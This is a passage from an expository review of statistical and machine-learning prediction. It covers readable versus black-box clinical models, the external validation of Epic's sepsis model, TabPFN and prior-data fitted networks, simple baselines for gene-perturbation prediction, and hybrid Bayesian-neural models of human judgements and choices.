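The readable model matched or beat the less readable ones on both problems. It again learned that asthma appeared to lower the risk, and its graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, just as suspiciously, appeared to do the same. The graph for heart rate revealed that the value was zero for 91 per cent of patients, apparently because staff had not entered normal heart rates.

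An expert can delete the asthma graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. But the records contain little evidence of how asthmatic patients fare without intensive care, so the expert has to use medical knowledge to set the size of the corrected effect. Retraining without the asthma column would be less safe, because the model could attribute part of asthma's effect to related predictors such as chronic lung disease.

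### The case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should design models to be understandable from the start. A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or whose owner keeps it secret. Many researchers accept black boxes and build a second, simpler model to explain their predictions. Rudin objects that such an explanation must sometimes be wrong, because one that always matched the original model could replace it. Even when the two agree, they may use different information. A model that predicts arrests from age and criminal record could have an "explanation" based on race, because race correlates with both.

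Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate. When a table has meaningful columns, methods often differ little in accuracy, and understanding a model helps people improve the data. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset, but correcting errors in the data made a significant difference.

One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a secret formula that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 inputs, so if people mistype 1 per cent of them, more than half of all forms contain an error. On data from one Florida county, three rules about age, sex and earlier offences did about as well. An algorithm found these rules by minimizing

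share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, a rule has to remove at least one percentage point of error to earn its place.

Doctors have long used scoring systems that add up a few whole-number points, which are in effect logistic regressions with rounded coefficients. Rudin notes that simply rounding the coefficients tends to give poor results, and that finding the best whole numbers is a hard computational problem. Readable models also require expert time, which Rudin thinks high-stakes decisions justify. Rudin proposes that, for some of these decisions, the law should forbid a black box if a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organizations to report how accurate a readable alternative is.

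Evidence from patient records supports much of this, but not for every readable model. Plain logistic regression scored 0.03 below the best methods at predicting readmission. That dataset had 3,956 predictors, so even with nearly 200,000 training patients, there were only about four readmissions per predictor.

### Readable parts and misread causes

The readmission model also shows how a structured model can become unreadable, because it has more than 4,000 terms. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can keep about seven things in mind at once. But Caruana and colleagues say that fewer than 100 terms usually matter for any one patient, and that a doctor can read them in order of importance.

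The paper's own example suggests that a short list of the largest terms may leave out much of what raises a patient's predicted risk. One patient had a 93 per cent predicted risk of readmission, compared with an average of 9 per cent. The six largest terms, mostly counts of recent hospital stays, add 1.49 to the log odds. Going from the average to 93 per cent takes an increase of about 4.95 in the log odds, so these six terms account for only about 30 per cent of it.

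A second objection is that people may draw the wrong conclusions from a model they can read. The asthma coefficient matched the recorded deaths, but a reader could easily take it to mean that asthma protects people. Caruana and colleagues warn against interpreting their graphs causally, since adding or removing a predictor and retraining the model can change the graphs for the other predictors. Their graph for age jumps at 67, which might reflect retirement, a change of health insurance or chance.

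Inspection also works only if someone notices the error. The asthma term stood out because it contradicted what doctors knew. If intensive care had only halved the apparent danger of asthma, the coefficient would have had the expected sign and might have gone unnoticed. A readable model makes such errors easier to find, but it still takes a trial or a causal analysis to establish what a treatment does.

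### A sepsis model in new hospitals

A model can also fail simply because it is used somewhere new. Epic, which sells electronic record systems, supplies hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reports a pooled AUC of 0.65 from independent evaluations on 922,754 patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that results from individual evaluations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

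Some models lose less accuracy on new patients. Epic's model for unplanned readmission had a pooled AUC of 0.70 in outside tests, compared with the 0.73 the company reported. Zhang and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy in seven studies of preterm birth that tested their models on patients from another place or period. But only 11 of the 90 studies they reviewed ran such a test, and about half of those 11 used later patients from the same source.

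Epic has since released a second version of its sepsis model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Even so, most of its alarms may be false. If 5 per cent of patients develop sepsis, and a model flags 80 per cent of them and 15 per cent of everyone else, then out of 1,000 patients it flags 40 with sepsis and about 143 without it. Only 22 per cent of its alarms are correct. The study also found a low proportion of correct alarms and a heavy burden on staff. It recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients.

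If a model predicts sepsis poorly at a hospital, the remedy depends on what has changed. If only the overall rate of sepsis differs, the hospital can correct any model's predictions by adding the same number to every patient's log odds. If the predictors relate differently to the outcome, the model needs refitting, and the hospital usually has to wait for the company to do this if the model is proprietary.

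## Small data tables and networks trained on simulated ones

Random forests and other flexible methods often needed hundreds of events per variable because they learned only from the patient table they were given. A prior-data fitted network trains on millions of simulated tables before it receives a real one, so it may need far fewer rows. Researchers write the simulator, which takes the place of a prior, and the network learns to do the inference.

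### Training on simulated tables

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, introduced the method. Training repeats five steps:

1. Draw a random data-generating process from the prior, such as a rule that links three inputs to an outcome.
2. Use that process to simulate a table.
3. Hide the outcomes in some of the rows.
4. Give the whole table to a transformer, which outputs a probability for each possible value of the hidden outcomes.
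5. Adjust the transformer's parameters so that the true values become more probable, then start again with a new process.

The quantity that training minimizes is the average of

−log q(y | x, D)

where D is the set of rows with visible outcomes, x is the rest of a row whose outcome is hidden, y is that outcome, and q is the probability the network gave it. A probability of 0.9 for the true outcome costs 0.11, while a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6.

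After training, the network's parameters stay fixed. A user supplies a real table and a new row, and the network returns a prediction for that row in a single pass. It learns from the table supplied as input, which researchers call in-context learning.

### Why the predictions become Bayesian

The gardener's seeds show why this works. Suppose the simulator draws a sprouting rate between 0 and 1, with every value equally probable, then simulates six seeds and hides the result for the sixth. One simulated table in six has exactly four sprouts among the first five seeds. In 5/7 of those tables, the sixth seed sprouts too. The network can't tell these tables apart, so it has to give them all the same probability q, and its average loss on them is

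−(5/7) log q − (2/7) log(1 − q)

The expected log loss is smallest at q = 5/7, where it equals 0.598. Predicting 0.8, the observed frequency, would give a loss of 0.619. Training therefore pushes the network towards the Bayesian answer, although nobody programs Bayes' rule into it.

The same argument works for any simulator. Let p be the exact Bayesian predictive distribution for a hidden outcome, given the visible rows. Müller and colleagues show that

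average loss = average of [H(p) + KL(p‖q)]

H(p) is the entropy of p, the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect Bayesian, and the network can't change it. KL(p‖q) measures how far the network's distribution is from the exact one. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Lowering the average loss therefore always brings the network closer to the exact answer, averaged over simulated tables. A network of limited size and training will still fall somewhat short, and the result gives no guarantee for a real table that the simulator would hardly ever produce.

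Prior-data fitted networks are appealing because they are fast. Exact Bayesian prediction averages over every process that could have produced the data, which is usually impossible to calculate, and standard approximations have to be computed again for each new dataset. A prior-data fitted network moves that computation to a single pre-training phase (*Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, 2025), an approach called amortized inference.

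Müller and colleagues first tested a network trained on datasets simulated from Gaussian processes, a family of priors over functions for which the exact answer is known. The network's predictions were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and they improved with more simulated datasets. No exact formula exists when the smoothness and scale of the functions are also unknown, but the network still came closer to the true predictive distribution than two standard approximations did. It was over 200 times faster than one and at least 1,000 times faster than the other.

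The method requires only that someone can simulate data from the prior. Müller and colleagues wrote a simple handwriting simulator and used it to train a network for Omniglot.

### TabPFN

In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) applied the method to ordinary data tables. They trained their network, TabPFN, on about 100 million simulated tables and no real ones, which took two weeks on eight graphics processors.

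For each table, the simulator draws a random causal graph, whose arrows show which variables influence others. It feeds random noise into the graph's starting points and passes the values along the arrows. Each arrow applies a randomly chosen function, such as a small neural network or a decision tree, and adds more noise. The simulator then picks some variables as columns and one as the outcome. It may also distort the values, round them or delete some.

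The simulator contains general assumptions about tables, such as that some columns are unrelated to the outcome and that some relationships are smooth while others change abruptly. It contains no medical or other subject knowledge, because none of these variables stands for anything in particular.

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 29 classification and 28 regression datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. The competing methods included linear models, random forests, ordinary neural networks and three boosted-tree programs, of which CatBoost was the strongest. The researchers allowed up to four hours for tuning each method's settings. The scores in the table run from 0 for the worst method on a dataset to 1 for the best.

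| Task | TabPFN | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, default settings | 0.939 | 0.752 |
| Classification, tuned | 0.952 | 0.822 |
| Regression, default settings | 0.923 | 0.872 |
| Regression, tuned | 0.968 | 0.875 |

With default settings, TabPFN took an average of 2.8 seconds on a classification dataset and did better than every competitor did after four hours of tuning. It also beat AutoGluon, a program that tunes and combines many methods, scoring 0.939 to AutoGluon's 0.914. TabPFN matched CatBoost when given only half the training rows CatBoost had, which is direct evidence that it learns more from the same amount of data.

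The scaling can exaggerate the gaps between methods. If the AUCs of all methods on some dataset lay between 0.80 and 0.82, a scaled lead of 0.187 would amount to less than 0.004 in AUC. TabPFN is also slow at making predictions. With 10,000 training rows and ten columns, it took 0.2 seconds to predict one new case, a thousand times longer than CatBoost.

### Newer versions and larger tables

Later versions can handle much larger tables. According to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the original TabPFN from 2023 could take only 1,000 rows and 100 columns. In May, *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report from the network's developer, Prior Labs, described a version that can take tables with a million rows if they have no more than 200 columns. In September, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) introduced a version that can take a million rows and 6,000 columns at once.

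The company reports that members of the TabPFN-3.5 family ranked first on seven benchmarks. On average, they won 89 per cent of comparisons with each benchmark's best method that was not a foundation model (a large pre-trained network intended for many tasks).

Other benchmarks show that foundation models predict well on small tables. *TabArena* (2025) compared 16 methods on 51 datasets and found that foundation models matched or beat boosted trees on small data. *Beyond IID* (2026) extended the comparison to 142 datasets, including harder ones. At least one foundation model clearly beat all the conventional methods on half the datasets and matched the best of them on another fifth. Several researchers behind this benchmark also develop TabPFN or competing methods.

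Tuned trees and ordinary neural networks were clearly better on the remaining 42 datasets. Training sets of more than 100,000 rows and grouped data explained most of these losses. Pre-training matters less when the task data are plentiful. In grouped data, the test rows come from a hospital, country or other source that is missing from the training rows, which creates a distribution shift, as when the sepsis model was used in new hospitals.

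TabPFN-3.5 has narrowed both gaps. Prior Labs reports that tuned neural networks still lead on large tables, grouped tables, and tables whose test rows are later than their training rows. On the last two kinds, however, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best conventional methods when the tables have up to 100,000 rows. For some grouped datasets, the company gave TabPFN each row's group, which the benchmark's usual procedure does not do.

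### Independent tests on medical records

TabPFN's lead mostly disappears in medical tests by researchers outside the company. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN-2.5 with twelve established methods on twelve prediction tasks, with 788 to 139,528 patients. TabPFN beat the best established method on two tasks and lost on ten, mostly by less than 0.02 in AUC. Boosted trees were usually the best established method, and TabPFN typically took more than five times as long as the winning method.

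This comparison somewhat disadvantages TabPFN, because on each task it was compared with whichever of the twelve methods had scored highest on the test patients. But the 21 earlier clinical studies that Shaktah and colleagues cite are also evenly divided, with seven favouring TabPFN, seven favouring established methods and seven giving mixed results.

Table size seems to matter in medicine as well. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports that TabPFN-3 scored higher than the boosted-tree program XGBoost on small datasets about diabetes (0.842 against 0.828) and heart disease (0.901 against 0.885). It scored lower on two large intensive-care databases, MIMIC (0.792 against 0.819) and eICU (0.759 against 0.792).

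A Bayesian predictor should be well calibrated if its prior is right, but real records can't show whether a predicted risk of 20 per cent is correct for a given patient. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) therefore used simulated patients whose true risks were known. It compared three foundation models, TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2, with a form of logistic regression designed for rare outcomes.

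In 44 of the 48 main scenarios, the predictions of TabPFN-3.5 and the regression were about equally far from the true risks. TabPFN-3.5 was closer in the other four, which all had 200 patients and a 3 per cent event rate, or about six events. With so little data, the regression's predictions were far too extreme.

Even 3,000 patients were often too few for good calibration. The table shows how often, in samples of that size, each method's predicted risks were close to the truth in both average and spread.

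| Event rate | Regression, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 35–50% | 1–3% |
| 10% | 63–78% | 8–13% |
| 30% | 75–83% | 29–39% |

TabICLv2 did worse partly because its developers set it to divide the log odds by 0.9. This makes every prediction more extreme, turning a risk of 3 per cent into about 2.1 per cent. In the scenarios where Ebrahim removed this step, the calibration error fell by up to about half with 3,000 patients. An adjustment made after training can move a network's predictions away from the Bayesian answer, even if training brought them close to it.

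Foundation models also lack the readable parts that let doctors find and change the asthma term in the pneumonia model. Software can estimate how much each column influenced TabPFN's predictions. On one heart disease task, Shaktah and colleagues found that typically seven to ten of TabPFN's twenty most important columns were also among the top twenty for each established method. Rudin's objection to explaining a black box afterwards applies to these estimates, which also give doctors no coefficient to correct.

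### Supplying the prior as examples

A prior-data fitted network has its simulator's prior built into its parameters. If the simulated seeds it trained on had evenly spread sprouting rates, a gardener who knows that similar varieties sprout about 90 per cent of the time can't build that knowledge into the network without retraining it.

*Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (Zhu, Oermann and Cho, 2026) solves this by placing related datasets before the one of interest in the network's input. The gardener would supply records of other varieties first, then the five new seeds. The network can infer typical rates from the other varieties, so the same network can work with many priors.

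In the first experiment, each dataset had eight inputs and an output equal to their weighted sum plus noise. The network received twenty related datasets of 50 examples each, followed by examples from a new one. All the weights in a group of datasets came from a normal distribution whose mean μ varied from group to group between −8 and 8.

Zhu and colleagues compared the network with two Bayesian reference models that used the correct equations. One was given μ, while the other, a hierarchical model, had to infer μ from the same twenty datasets the network had. They scored predictions by their KL distance from those of the model that was given μ.

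When the prior family matched the one used in training, the network's predictions were nearly identical to the hierarchical model's. A network without the related datasets did worse. In a version with yes-or-no outcomes, its disadvantage was clear after five examples of the new task but had almost disappeared after twenty, because the prior matters less as evidence accumulates.

The network might have been pooling all the data, as if the gardener counted other varieties' seeds as seeds of the new one. Zhu and colleagues checked this by comparing the network with a Bayesian model that pooled the data in this way. The network's predictions were much closer to those of the model that used the true prior.

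When the prior shifted, the results depended on the size and kind of shift. The network was more accurate than the hierarchical model when μ was outside the range of −8 to 8 and there were few examples of the new task. The hierarchical model assigned zero probability to any μ outside that range, so it could not adapt. A modeller could fix this by widening the range, whereas a network's ability to extrapolate is hard to predict.

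Zhu and colleagues then made extreme weights more common by using Student's t-distributions, which have heavier tails than the normal distribution. A network trained only on light tails worked on moderately heavier ones but failed when the tails were too heavy for the distribution to have a finite variance. When trained on a mixture that included very heavy tails, the network made close to the best possible predictions across the whole range. When they narrowed or widened the hierarchical model's assumptions about the tails, it failed and succeeded in almost the same cases as the network.

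The researchers made the hidden process complex by bending the distribution of weights into spirals, using a random table of 64 numbers for each group of datasets. The network was about as accurate as the hierarchical model and orders of magnitude faster.

These tests all used simulated data for which someone could write the correct Bayesian model. The researchers also tested a real problem, predicting air temperature from place, date and elevation using ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. With training data from throughout 2019, adding two related datasets improved the predictions, and the improvement carried over to 2020.

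When the network trained on January to June and predicted July to December, adding the same related datasets raised the average squared error from 0.007 to 1.254, a factor of about 180. Validation on data from late June did not reveal the problem, because the related datasets still improved predictions for that period.

### Two gene edits and a sum

Biologists have pre-trained networks on measurements from millions of real cells, hoping to predict the results of experiments that nobody has done. One task is to predict the effect of changing the activity of two genes at once, since there are far too many pairs to test them all.

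Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven networks on this task. Five of them, including scGPT and scFoundation, were foundation models for cells. The other two were GEARS and CPA. The researchers compared them with a rule that simply adds the effects of the two edits:

predicted activity = activity after edit A + activity after edit B − activity without edits

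The rule adds effects on a logarithmic scale, so they multiply on the original scale. If edit A doubles the activity of a third gene and edit B triples it, the rule predicts that both together will raise it sixfold. The rule has no parameters to fit, but it needs measurements of each edit alone.

The data came from a leukaemia cell line in which scientists had increased the activity of 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes, without altering the genes' sequences. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues trained the networks on all 100 single-gene changes and 62 of the pairs, then had them predict the other 62 pairs. They repeated this with five random splits. They measured error as the distance between predicted and observed activity across the 1,000 most active genes.

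All seven networks had substantially larger errors than the additive rule, even though the rule did not use the 62 training pairs. The ranking was the same for other sets of genes and for a correlation-based measure.

The additive rule is hard to beat because it is nearly always close to correct. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues looked for interactions, cases where the combined effect differed from the sum by more than chance would explain, and found 5,035 among 124,000 measurements, or about 4 per cent. The additive rule can't identify these exceptions by definition, so a network that could would still have been useful, but none of the networks found them better than a rule predicting that the edits change nothing. The networks mostly predicted that a combined effect would be weaker than the sum, and rarely identified cases where it was stronger.

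The additive rule doesn't work for a gene that nobody has edited before. For such genes, the baselines were a small linear model and an even simpler rule that predicts the average effect of all the edits in the training data. No network consistently beat either baseline on three further datasets.

### The dispute over baselines and metrics

On PREreview, a site for comments on preprints, a review of an early version objected that the researchers used different simple models for single and double edits, while each network had to handle both. It also argued that they described the networks' training too briefly to rule out overfitting. The researchers had asked the networks' developers to check their code. CPA's developers sent a correction, but it made CPA's results worse, so the published paper used the original code.

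Other teams have reached similar results. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), at Pfizer, found in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* that a simple baseline outperformed the leading networks. *Systema* reports that simple averages did about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT across ten datasets. Earlier tests often used weaker baselines. For single-gene edits, for example, *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* compared its network with CPA, with a rule that predicts no change, and with a model that passes effects along an inferred gene network.

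A more fundamental objection is that the error measures reward predicting the average effect. Wenkel, Tu and colleagues point out in *TxPert* that cells respond to many different edits with the same general stress reaction. A prediction of the average effect captures that reaction and so scores well, but it does not show how one edit differs from another, which a drug developer needs to know. The paper therefore adds a retrieval test, which measures how well a prediction matches the right edit compared with others.

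For single edits, the methods ranked differently depending on the measure. GEARS did worse than the simple baseline on correlation, but the baseline was the weakest method on retrieval.

Wenkel and colleagues also built TxPert, a hybrid network that beat the additive rule on double edits, as measured by correlation. It takes in maps of known relationships between genes, drawn from public databases and the company's own experiments. When the researchers randomly rewired the links in one of these maps, accuracy on single edits fell steadily, so the network was using that knowledge. The result comes from the network's developers, who chose its best version for each task.

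Simple methods have matched neural networks on related problems. *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines* (Sun, Zhu and Chen, 2026) tests predictions of whether a gene's activity will change, or in which direction. Predicting each gene's most common outcome was right 62 to 80 per cent of the time on selected benchmark data, but was much less accurate on the full data. On the full data, a method that copies the most similar known cases still matched systems based on language models. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports a similar result for predicting how new groups of cells respond to a known stimulus.

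Foundation models do better on certain measures in some newer benchmarks. The review article *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that "the jury is still out" and recommends choosing measures to suit the intended use. The additive rule remains a strong choice for predicting overall activity after two edits when the effect of each edit alone has been measured. An average cannot distinguish the effects of unfamiliar edits, but a network given information about how genes are related has a better chance of doing so.

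### Pre-training data that resemble the task

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tested whether the networks had learned anything useful in pre-training by putting the numerical descriptions of genes from scGPT and scFoundation into their small linear model. With these descriptions, the linear model predicted better than the average-effect rule, but not consistently better than the same model with descriptions derived from the training data alone.

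Pre-training on other edits did help. When the linear model used descriptions learned from edits in a different cell line, it consistently outperformed every other method. Its predictions were most accurate for genes that behaved similarly in the two cell lines. A large collection of ordinary cells shows which genes tend to be active together, but may reveal little about what happens when someone forces one of those genes to change.

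TabPFN's pre-training is much closer to its task, because each simulated table, like a real one, has some outcomes visible and others to predict. When tests showed weaknesses on wide and grouped tables, Prior Labs changed the simulator to produce more such tables, and TabPFN-3.5 improved on both kinds. The company also enlarged the network, so the new simulator may not account for all of the improvement. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* lists another version of TabPFN that was pre-trained further on real tables.

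Whether pre-training can replace a hand-written model therefore depends more on how closely the pre-training data resemble the task than on the amount of data. Data from millions of cells were less useful than a much smaller set of edits, and temperatures from half a year predicted the other half poorly. Someone still has to judge that resemblance, and with TabPFN, much of the work of writing a model now goes into writing the simulator.

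## Predicting human judgements with a Bayesian model, a network or both

A network trained on simulated data learns the simulator's mistakes, but further training on real data may correct some of them. Psychologists have tried this on human judgements, which are expensive to collect and often differ from the ideal answer. The aim, unlike in inverse planning, is to predict the answers people give, including the wrong ones.

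### The number game

In the number game, which Joshua Tenenbaum introduced in 1999, a hidden computer program generates certain numbers from 1 to 100. Participants see a few of them, such as 60, 80, 10 and 30, and judge whether the program is likely to generate others, such as 20 or 53.

Tenenbaum's Bayesian model treats each possible rule as a hypothesis h, which is a set of numbers. It assumes that the program picks numbers from the set at random, so each has probability 1/|h|, where |h| is the size of the set. The likelihood of n examples is therefore (1/|h|)ⁿ if they all belong to the set, and zero otherwise. The table shows the posterior for three hypotheses with equal prior probability.

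| Hypothesis | Size of set | After 60 | After 60, 80, 10 and 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 10 | 10 | 0.59 | 0.940 |
| Multiples of 5 | 20 | 0.29 | 0.059 |
| Even numbers | 50 | 0.12 | 0.002 |

All three rules fit all four examples, but the rule that covers the fewest numbers gains the most support. If the program were generating even numbers, the chance of getting four multiples of 10 in a row would be 1 in 625. Each matching example multiplies the odds of "multiples of 10" against "even numbers" by five, because there are 50 even numbers in the range and 10 multiples of 10.

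The predicted probability for a new number is the sum of the posterior probabilities of the hypotheses that contain it. The number 25 belongs only to the multiples of 5, so its probability falls from 0.29 to 0.06 as examples accumulate. The number 20 belongs to all three sets. None of the three contains 53, but the interval from 10 to 80 does. That interval has 71 members, so with an equal prior it would end up about 2,500 times less probable than "multiples of 10".

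The full model's 5,084 hypotheses are arithmetic rules and intervals. Its prior determines how strongly it favours arithmetic rules over intervals, and medium-sized intervals over smaller or larger ones.

### Imitating the model, then correcting it

In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang present a hybrid method called Bayesian distillation with behavioural tuning. For the number game, it works as follows:

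1. Draw a hypothesis from the Bayesian model's prior, generate some examples from it, and choose other numbers to ask about. Repeat this to make 100,000 simulated episodes.
2. Train a transformer with 30 million parameters to predict which of the other numbers belong. As with TabPFN, this pushes its answers towards the Bayesian ones.
3. Train it further on people's yes-or-no answers, and keep the version that best predicts a separate validation set.

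Nothing in the third step holds the network to the original prior, the original likelihood or even Bayes' rule.

The human answers covered 255 sets of examples, of which the researchers used 178 for tuning, 26 for validation and 51 for testing. Before tuning, the network's answers on the test sets had a correlation of 0.997 with the Bayesian model's, so the network had learned to imitate it closely. The table compares each method's predictions with people's answers. The typical error is the root mean squared difference between the predicted probability of a "yes" and the proportion of people who answered "yes". The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the method gave to people's actual answers, and values closer to zero are better.

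| Method | Correlation | Typical error | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, imitation and human data | 0.81 | 0.153 | −28,158 |
| Network, imitation only | 0.65 | 0.307 | −31,436 |
| Network, human data only | 0.54 | 0.221 | −31,465 |
| Bayesian model | 0.66 | 0.302 | −31,333 |
| Bayesian model, fitted prior | 0.67 | 0.301 | −31,419 |
| Bayesian model, fitted prior and likelihood | 0.78 | 0.166 | −28,737 |

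The network trained only on human data had the lowest correlation, since 178 sets are very few for a network of that size. But its typical error was smaller than the Bayesian model's, probably because the Bayesian model is often much more confident than people.

The last two rows show whether the Bayesian model improves in the same way when it is fitted to the same human answers. Fitting a separate prior probability for every hypothesis didn't help. In the final version, each hypothesis could also give any probability to any number, which brought the total to 518,569 parameters. This version achieved about four-fifths of the hybrid's gain in log-likelihood. Most of the gain therefore came from starting with the Bayesian model and using human data to loosen its assumptions about which numbers fit each rule, and the network added a smaller improvement. This kind of fitting was possible because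 the number-game model can also run as a small neural network, which most Bayesian models can't.

### Even numbers and final digits

To find out what the tuning had changed, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang approximated the network's answers with a weighted mixture of a few of the original hypotheses.

One test set contained 66 and 78. The Bayesian model gave "multiples of 6" a probability of 0.53 and "even numbers" 0.05. The sizes of the sets alone would produce a similar ratio. There are 16 multiples of 6 and 50 even numbers, so two examples favour the smaller set by (50/16)², or about ten to one. People mostly missed the "multiples of 6" pattern or found it unconvincing. After tuning, "even numbers" had a weight of 0.46.

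Another set contained 8, 80 and 48. The Bayesian model gave "multiples of 8" a probability of 0.89. The tuned network gave weights of 0.26 to "multiples of 8", 0.24 to "ending in 8" and 0.17 to "even numbers". The Bayesian model rules out "ending in 8" because 80 does not end in 8, but people seem willing to accept a rule with an exception. People also accepted all the numbers in the 80s, which the tuned network did not predict.

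Both changes suggest that people prefer rules they can spot easily to rules that fit most tightly. A modeller could now add this preference to the Bayesian model by hand, for example by raising the prior for even numbers and allowing exceptions to rules about final digits.

### Logical rules, categories and an invented language

The researchers tested the same network design on three other tasks. In the first, people learned which objects in a group were "wudsy", according to rules such as "blue or a circle" or "the largest blue object in the set". In the second, younger and older adults sorted objects that differed in shape, colour and size into two categories. In the third, people learned instructions in an invented language and followed new combinations of them. The table gives log-likelihoods, which can be compared only within a column because the number of answers differs between columns.

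| Method | Logical rules | Categories | Invented language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, imitation and human data | −69,424 | −5,261 | −344 |
| Network, imitation only | −77,250 | −5,601 | −466 |
| Network, human data only | −106,926 | −5,925 | −1,654 |
| Bayesian model | −79,023 | −5,554 | – |

The hybrid predicted best on every task, and the network without the Bayesian stage predicted worst. The researchers did not build a way to calculate exact Bayesian answers for the invented language, so that column has no Bayesian score.

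Most of the rules in the test of logical rules had also appeared in the tuning data with different objects, so the test was easier than it looks. But on eleven rules not in the tuning data, tuning on human data still improved the log-likelihood by at least 482 points in each of five runs.

The category task also tests distribution shift. A network tuned on one study predicted participants' judgements in a study conducted six years later almost as well as a network tuned on that later study. Their log-likelihoods were −5,331 and −5,299, compared with −5,566 for a network not tuned on human data. What the first network learned therefore carried over to a different group of participants.

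For the invented language, the researchers tuned the network on answers from 166 people and tested it on answers from 23 others. People followed the rules in about 80 per cent of their answers. One pattern, giving exactly one output symbol for each input word, accounted for 24 per cent of their errors. It accounted for 10 per cent of errors in the network without human data and 44 per cent in the tuned network, so tuning raised the share well above the human level.

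A structured model often treats such habits as noise. The best earlier Bayesian model of the logical rules attributed about half of people's labels to random responding. The researchers left this noise out of their simulated episodes and relied on the tuning to account for people's departures from the rules. In informal trials, less noise in the simulation tended to improve the final predictions, but the researchers have not tested this systematically.

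### Choosing between gambles

Most people prefer a certain $0 to an even chance of winning or losing $100, although the gamble is also worth $0 on average. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, accounts for this by giving each gamble a subjective value:

V = Σ π(pᵢ) v(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a possible payoff and pᵢ its probability. The function v turns payoffs into subjective values, and π turns probabilities into decision weights. If losses count double and the weights equal the probabilities, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200, or −50, so the certain $0 is better.

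A newer psychological model, BEAST, starts from each gamble's average payoff and adds four tendencies. People may expect the worst outcome, treat all outcomes as equally likely, attend mainly to whether they win or lose, or try to avoid immediate regret.

In 2015, researchers held a competition to predict what proportion of people would choose each gamble in a set of no more than 150 problems. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) compared methods on the competition's data.

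| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Neural network, gambles only | 0.0739 |
| Random forest, gambles only | 0.0613 |
| BEAST | 0.0099 |
| Neural network, inputs from theory | 0.0181 |
| Random forest, inputs from theory | 0.0087 |
| Combined methods, with BEAST's prediction as an input | 0.0070 |
| Neural network pre-trained on BEAST | 0.0053 |

An error of 0.0739 means that predictions were typically off by 27 percentage points, while 0.0053 corresponds to about 7 points.

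This table includes two ways to combine theory and machine learning. One is to calculate quantities that psychologists consider important, such as how likely one gamble is to pay more than the other, and give them to the learning method as inputs. Noti, Levi and colleagues (2016) did this in *Behavior-Based Machine-Learning* and outperformed every other learning-based entry in the competition. This approach requires someone to break the theory down into useful inputs.

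Bourgin and colleagues avoided that work by training a network to imitate BEAST on about 100,000 simulated problems, then tuning it on human choices. This is the same two-stage approach as in the number game, although BEAST is not a Bayesian model.

### When the experiments became large

Bourgin and colleagues collected 242,879 human choices on 13,006 problems through an online work platform. With 1 per cent of the training data, or about 100 problems, a network first trained to imitate the psychological model BEAST had less than half the error of a network trained from scratch (0.016 compared with 0.039). With all the training data, about 10,400 problems, the two errors were almost the same (0.00945 and 0.00947).

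In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues used 9,831 of these online problems to test which psychological assumptions limit predictive accuracy. They built neural networks that were constrained to fit a given theory but learned the theory's functions from data. The table shows how often each network correctly predicted which gamble most people preferred.

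| What the network may learn | Correct |
|---|---|
| How people value payoffs | 81.41% |
| How people value payoffs and weigh probabilities | 82.33% |
| Any relation between the two gambles and the choice | 84.81% |
| A mixture of simple theories, chosen to suit each problem | 84.15% |

The second row is a version of prospect theory with learned curves. The unrestricted network in the third row predicted better mainly because it let the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble, which prospect theory doesn't allow. Researchers' theories tended to predict better than the networks on samples as small as those in earlier experiments, and worse on larger ones. BEAST predicted best with little data, but the unrestricted network overtook it with more data.

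The team built the mixture in the last row to try to recover a readable theory. They looked for problems on which the unrestricted network did much better than a simple theory, and in many of these, every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other. The mixture predicts a fixed probability for such cases. For all others, it blends two curves for valuing payoffs and two for weighing probabilities, and small networks set the proportions. It generalized about as well as the unrestricted network and needed less data. When the researchers adjusted it to individual participants, its mean squared error was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for prospect theory.

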